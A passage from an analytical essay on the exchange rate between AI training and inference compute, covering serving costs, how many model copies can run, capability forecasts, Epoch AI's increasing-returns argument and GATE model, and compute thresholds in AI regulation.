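The report measures the exchange in FLOP, while companies pay in dollars. Erdil's formula, c/(1 + c), gives training's share of spending even if a FLOP costs more in inference than in training, because c describes proportional changes. But the formula requires each price to stay constant as the developer moves along the curve, and the price of a FLOP in inference can vary a great deal.

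This is because chips spend time moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on 72 linked Nvidia chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

The chips can process all the input tokens in parallel, so this step is limited by the speed of arithmetic and takes about 1 millisecond per user. The output comes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again. For 1,000 output tokens, these reads take 868 milliseconds in total, however many users share the chips. Reading the stored context of each conversation adds about half a millisecond per user, and the arithmetic adds 0.3 milliseconds. With a single user, the chips would therefore do arithmetic for just over a millisecond and spend most of a second reading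 memory.

When many users are served together, they share each read of the parameters. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at around 870 simultaneous users. Real systems also run slower than specified. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed.

Overtraining reduces both the arithmetic and the number of parameters to read, so most of its saving in FLOP should carry over to serving costs. Repeated sampling may be cheaper than you would expect from its FLOP count, because the samples share a prompt and can run in parallel. A long chain of thought may cost more than you would expect, because its tokens must be generated one after another and the stored context keeps growing.

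Hardware trends also differ by measure. Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them, as well as by FLOP per second. Using this index and chip sales data, Li found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Counting only FLOP would have underestimated that year's growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

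### How many copies can run

When a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the finished model. Villalobos and Atkinson don't calculate how many copies, but their figures for GPT-3 allow a rough estimate.

If training took 100 days, performing 3 × 10²³ FLOP required about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A copy that processes 10 tokens per second needs 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so the training chips can run about 11,600 copies at once. This assumes that the chips do arithmetic as efficiently in inference as in training, which is optimistic given the memory limits above.

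The report's exchange rates then give:

| Model | Chips | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Those that trained it | 11,600 |
| Overtrained version with 0.7 OOM cheaper inference | The same | 58,000 |
| GPT-3 with 1.45 OOM more inference compute per task | The same | 410 |
| Larger model trained with ten times the compute | Ten times as many | 36,600 |

The overtrained version performs like GPT-3 and lets the developer run five times as many copies, but training it takes about 16 times as much compute (1.2 OOM). On the same chips, a 100-day training run would take more than four years, so the developer would need extra chips for training even if it didn't use them afterwards.

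The last two rows also match in performance, at least on tasks like AlphaCode's. In the third row, each copy works on 28 attempts at once and delivers its chosen answer at the usual pace. By the square-root rule, the larger model in the fourth row takes about 3.2 times as much compute per token, but its developer has ten times as many chips and can run 89 times as many copies. If both developers had the same number of chips, the developer of the larger model could run about 9 times as many.

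A simpler estimate of the number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, and inference takes 2N FLOP per token, so N cancels out. The training chips can run 3D/(tv) copies, where t is the training time in seconds and v is the speed of each copy in tokens per second. If a model was trained on 40 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.4 million copies at 10 tokens per second. Developers who overtrain their models therefore finish training with enough chips to run many more copies.

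Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the world's chips could run, using projected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production. Hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with the most capable current models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Even across the whole industry, then, using more capable agents could mean running far fewer of them.

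### The first human-level systems

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers improve their models mainly by using more inference compute. If each task takes 100 times as much (2 OOM), the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies. The 2 OOM increase would reduce that to tens of thousands.

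Ord's 1% isn't quite right as a comparison with an equally powerful model that owes its performance to training, because such a model would usually be larger and take more compute to run. At the report's rate for repeated sampling, 2 OOM of inference replaces about 1.4 OOM of training, and a model trained with that much more compute would use about five times as much compute per token. On equal numbers of chips, the augmented model would have about 5% as many copies as the larger one. If each developer has only the chips that trained its own model, the figure is about 0.2%.

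If training produces the first AI systems that can do a job as well as people, Ord expects that running them may cost much less than human wages. Companies could then deploy them immediately and spend the profits on chips to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference compute could make the systems up to ten times more expensive to run. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them and policymakers a chance to see them before they transformed the economy. Ord says a developer could also keep the number of copies the same and run each one 100 times slower, possibly slower than a person.

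The length of this period depends partly on how fast inference capacity grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity for a fixed model is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. At that rate, it would take almost four years to grow a hundredfold. More efficient software would shorten the period, as would training a new model that reaches the same performance with less inference. Some uses would be possible right away. A company could afford to run an expensive system on a few valuable problems, and tens of thousands of copies might be enough to speed up its own AI research.

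## What the exchange means for capability forecasts

Forecasters often estimate future AI capabilities from the growth of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson argued that such forecasts can be years too late for some users, because extra inference compute can give them the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet.

### Reaching the next generation early

"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" argues that a developer's own staff, or a small number of customers, could get next-generation performance on some tasks from a current model. The argument has three premises. Companies that serve many users want to keep inference costs low, so their public models use little compute per task. Extra inference compute can sometimes improve a model as much as training it with two orders of magnitude more compute, which is roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 if we ignore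 better algorithms. And a user with only a few tasks can afford the extra inference compute, even though a company couldn't afford it for everyone.

The figure of 2 OOM is the least certain part. Overtraining and pruning help reduce the compute that public models need for inference, but users can't undo them and can only add reasoning, search or repeated sampling. By the report's estimates, sampling replaces only 1 OOM of training compute when answers are hard to verify, so reaching 2 OOM takes a combination of techniques or a task whose answers are easy to verify.

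Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, or 0.7 OOM. At that rate, 2 OOM takes 2.9 years, which is how early the next generation would arrive. Epoch AI's 90% interval for this growth, a factor of 4 to 6 a year, gives 2.6 to 3.3 years. The wait could get longer, because Epoch AI expects training runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer stops being worthwhile. Without the contribution from longer runs, 2 OOM would take about 3.6 years.

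Better algorithms shorten the lead, since later models need less compute for the same performance. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, cites estimates of about 0.4 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress a year. Adding this to the growth in compute reduces the lead to 1.8 years.

### How the predictions have fared

Villalobos and Atkinson seem to have been roughly right about the size of the effect but wrong about who would benefit. They expected that augmented models would not be available at scale. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and companies now sell such models to the general public.

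*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gives evidence on the size by comparing models by pretraining loss and capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1. The scores appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

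Non-reasoning models gain about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's version of the index. If the two versions have similar scales, o1's 15.5-point lead equals about 2.6 years of progress, close to the 2.9 years for one GPT generation. But some of that lead came from the extra training that taught o1 to reason, so 2.6 years is an upper estimate of what inference compute contributed.

The report's argument doesn't account for how easily developers can vary inference compute. A company can let the model reason longer on hard tasks and charge customers for the extra tokens, rather than choosing one level for everybody. The report's prediction holds up better for the most expensive settings. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

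Since the first reasoning models came out, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year. A single increase in inference compute should cause one jump, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. Two years of steady growth suggest either that developers keep increasing inference compute or that better training accounts for much of the gain. An analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so reasoning models probably don't explain all of it.

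Villalobos and Atkinson also expected few economically relevant tasks to have solutions that are easy to verify. Their examples of easily verified tasks were writing formal proofs and writing programs that pass automatic tests, and they named hacking and chip design as ones that might matter economically. Software is the clearest problem for this prediction, because it is a large industry and coding agents can run tests and revise their work many times. But tests miss many errors, so a lot of programming falls somewhere between easy and hard to verify.

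Mathematics fits the report's description better, since a proof checker rarely accepts a wrong proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18, 2026, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. This order suggests that the models reasoned their way to a proof and then checked it, instead of generating formal proofs until one passed. No figure for the inference compute seems to be public, so we can't compare it with the report's span of six orders of magnitude.

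*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. If tokens cost between $10 and $100 per million, that would pay for 1 to 10 billion tokens, which is 6 to 7 OOM more than the 1,000-token query that Epoch's report uses as an example of ordinary use. So people now pay for inference on the scale that Villalobos and Atkinson had in mind for a few important tasks. We can't work out an exchange rate between training and inference from this example, because we don't know how much more training a model would have needed to find the attack with less inference.

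### Train once, deploy many

In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI uses the exchange rate c to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning twice the compute produces more than twice the output. Human economies can get increasing returns from research, because a discovery makes everyone more productive. AI developers can also get them by training a model once and running any number of copies.

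Let f(T, I) be the output from training compute T and total inference compute I. The derivation makes two assumptions:

- Running twice as many copies of a model doubles output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
- Dividing training compute by x and multiplying inference compute by x^c leaves output unchanged, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first equation. Since g(1) is constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

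Doubling both training and inference compute therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+c). This multiplier is 4 if c is 1, the value Epoch AI takes from its earlier work. It is about 3 at the average rate for overtraining and 5.5 at the rate for repeated sampling with expensive verification. The result assumes that prices stay the same as output grows.

One objection is that the exchange works only over a few orders of magnitude. If x equals T, a single FLOP replaces an entire training run of perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, and no amount of inference could make up for that.

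Epoch AI replies that the exchange only has to work while the ratio of T to I stays within fixed limits. Suppose c is 1 and the ratio can vary from 0.1 to 10. A developer starts with 1 unit of training compute and 10 of inference. Switching to 10 of training and 1 of inference leaves output the same. The developer then runs 100 times as many copies, which raises inference compute to 100 units and multiplies output by 100. Both kinds of compute are now ten times their starting values, and output is 10^(1+c) times higher, as the formula predicts. The ratio is back at 0.1, so the developer can repeat the process.

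Epoch AI's general proof works the same way, but one exponent is wrong. If the limits on the ratio are k₁ and k₂, training compute can change by a factor of (k₂/k₁)^(1/(1+c)) in each step. The printed exponent, 1 + c, would take the ratio outside the limits. Correcting it doesn't affect the conclusion.

A more serious weakness of the reply is that each repetition requires another large cut in the inference compute needed for the same output, and for a fixed task those cuts run out. Overtraining can make a model at most about ten times smaller than the optimum at the same loss, and repeated sampling can't be reduced below one sample. Epoch AI accepts that there is a limit, since producing an original token must take at least about 1 FLOP, and concludes that returns increase only for some number of doublings. The report's spans of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude in training compute suggest about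 3 to 10 doublings for a fixed task. After that, returns keep increasing only if better models can also do more valuable tasks.

Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AIs make computer chips. It has K chips, uses a fraction q of them for training and the rest for inference, and turns all its output into more chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

More chips allow more training, which makes every chip used for inference more productive. The growth rate of K is (1 − q) × T^c, which rises with T for any positive c, so growth accelerates.

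Dividing the first equation by the second shows that K eventually grows in proportion to T^(1+c), so each doubling of K multiplies the growth rate by 2^(c/(1+c)). Epoch AI's informal estimate of 2^c is too high because it assumes that T doubles whenever K does. When c is 1, the correct factor is 1.4 instead of 2. Even so, in Epoch AI's example, with c = 1, q = ½ and both K and T starting at 1, the number of chips becomes infinite after about 3.14 units of time.

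This is a toy model in which chips never wear out and output is proportional to the number of AI workers. It shows that the exchange raises growth, but it can't be used to predict how fast a real economy would grow.

### The exchange in GATE

*GATE* includes the exchange in a larger simulation with limits on investment, energy and the supply of chips. Its equation for the most a model can do with extra inference is:

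C(T+ι) = C(T) × ι^(1/m)

Here C(T) is the effective compute of the largest training run, which adjusts for better algorithms. ι is the factor by which the model's inference compute is multiplied, and m is the same exchange rate as c. If a training run takes 10³⁰ FLOP, ι is 100 and m is 2, the model performs like one trained with 10³¹ FLOP.

The tradeoff between training and inference compute determines which tasks AI can do. Extra inference still costs money on each task, so the simulated economy uses it only where the benefit justifies the cost, and simple tasks stay cheap.

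*GATE* cites Villalobos and Atkinson for both of its settings. The default for m is 2, with a range of 1 to 4. The default maximum for ι is 10⁵, with a range of 10³ to 10⁷. The 10⁵ combines 4 orders of magnitude of extra inference, the midpoint of the 2 to 6 that *GATE* takes from the report, with 1 order of magnitude from less overtraining.

These defaults apply to every task, although an m of 2 matches only the report's average for tasks with easily verified answers. The other techniques average between about 0.6 and 1.45, rates at which the same extra inference would replace more training. But the report allows up to 5 OOM of extra inference only when answers are easy to verify. The two choices partly cancel out, and together they let inference replace 2.5 OOM of training, within the report's limit of 2 to 3 for combined techniques. The full ranges that *GATE* gives as reasonable allow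 anything from 0.75 to 7 OOM, so users of the simulation can get very different forecasts.

*GATE* assumes that a larger model can need less inference compute for a complex task, even though larger models usually use more compute per token. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Benjamin Golub asked for a clearer economic justification of this assumption and for the production function to be written out in the paper. He suggested that larger models might solve problems more directly. The assumption fits the two Llama models that Brown and colleagues tested on programming problems, where the larger one needed less total inference compute to reach the same coverage.

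In his review for Epoch AI, Ryan Greenblatt asked whether including inference compute affects *GATE*'s results. The default settings suggest that it could. They assume that the largest training run at the start of 2025 took 5 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP and that automating every task would require a run of about 10^36.5. Extra inference could cover 2.5 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude in that gap. The effect on the economy may be much smaller, though, if few tasks are worth 100,000 times the usual inference compute.

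### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. If extra inference can make up for less training, a model below a threshold may perform like one above it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* offers a rule of thumb for this:

Effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of inference

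In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8.

Ord's rule isn't independent support for the report's estimates, because he based it on Villalobos and Atkinson and on Jones, whose board-game experiments the report also used. His factor of 0.7 corresponds to a c of 1.43, almost the same as the report's rate for repeated sampling when solutions are hard to verify. But in the report that rate holds for only 1.45 OOM of inference, and Ord's example uses 4. Repeated sampling can extend to 4 OOM when solutions are easy to verify, but it then takes an average of 2 OOM of inference to replace each OOM of training, which would bring the model only to 10²⁶.

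Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's concern on four benchmarks and found that, in every release period, scores levelled off as models used more tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that thresholds remain useful.

The second finding doesn't contradict Ord, who compares a smaller model using a lot of inference with a larger model using less. More tokens did close such a gap on GPQA-diamond, but Ord's example depends on where the gains stop. The evidence on that is limited because each curve combines scores from different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model gets a larger budget. The curves also leave out repeated sampling. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the number of tokens at the highest score had generally grown over time, so the point where the gains stop may be moving.

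Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. o3 scored between 76% and 88%, compared with 13% or less for o1-mini. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either would benefit much from a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ord's later version of the argument is more cautious. He says inference complicates thresholds, but accepts that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute. He suggests either a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference, or testing capabilities directly with a lot of inference compute. A lower threshold for some models would make the rules more complicated. Direct testing would be possible under the EU's law but not under California's.

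Developers can also use inference to improve the next model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go using tree search, trained its network to predict the moves that the search chose, and repeated the process with the better network. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level even without search. The same method could make a temporary gain from inference permanent in language models, but Ord says it is unclear whether it would work. Under the EU's rules, inference used in this way counts as training compute, though oversight begins only when the developer puts the model on the market.

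### Better algorithms

Kaplan gives a separate reason to doubt that training compute predicts capability. Algorithms have improved so quickly that these improvements account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single training run. Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP.

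On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes post-training and worried that it undermines international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Extra inference improves a particular model but requires more compute on every task, whereas better algorithms reduce the training compute that every later model needs. Even a threshold that allowed for inference would therefore go out of date. At the 0.4 OOM a year that *GATE* cites, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two and a half years from now would match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today, and Kaplan's account suggests this could happen sooner.

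The rate of algorithmic progress also affects the estimate of how early some users can reach the next generation. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by 0.7 OOM, or about fivefold, a year. If algorithms improve at least as fast, 2 OOM of extra performance is worth less than a year and a half of progress. But outsiders have often overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses for training. If they have made the same mistake with other recent models, training compute has grown more slowly than fivefold a year, and algorithms produced part of the progress that forecasters attribute to compute.
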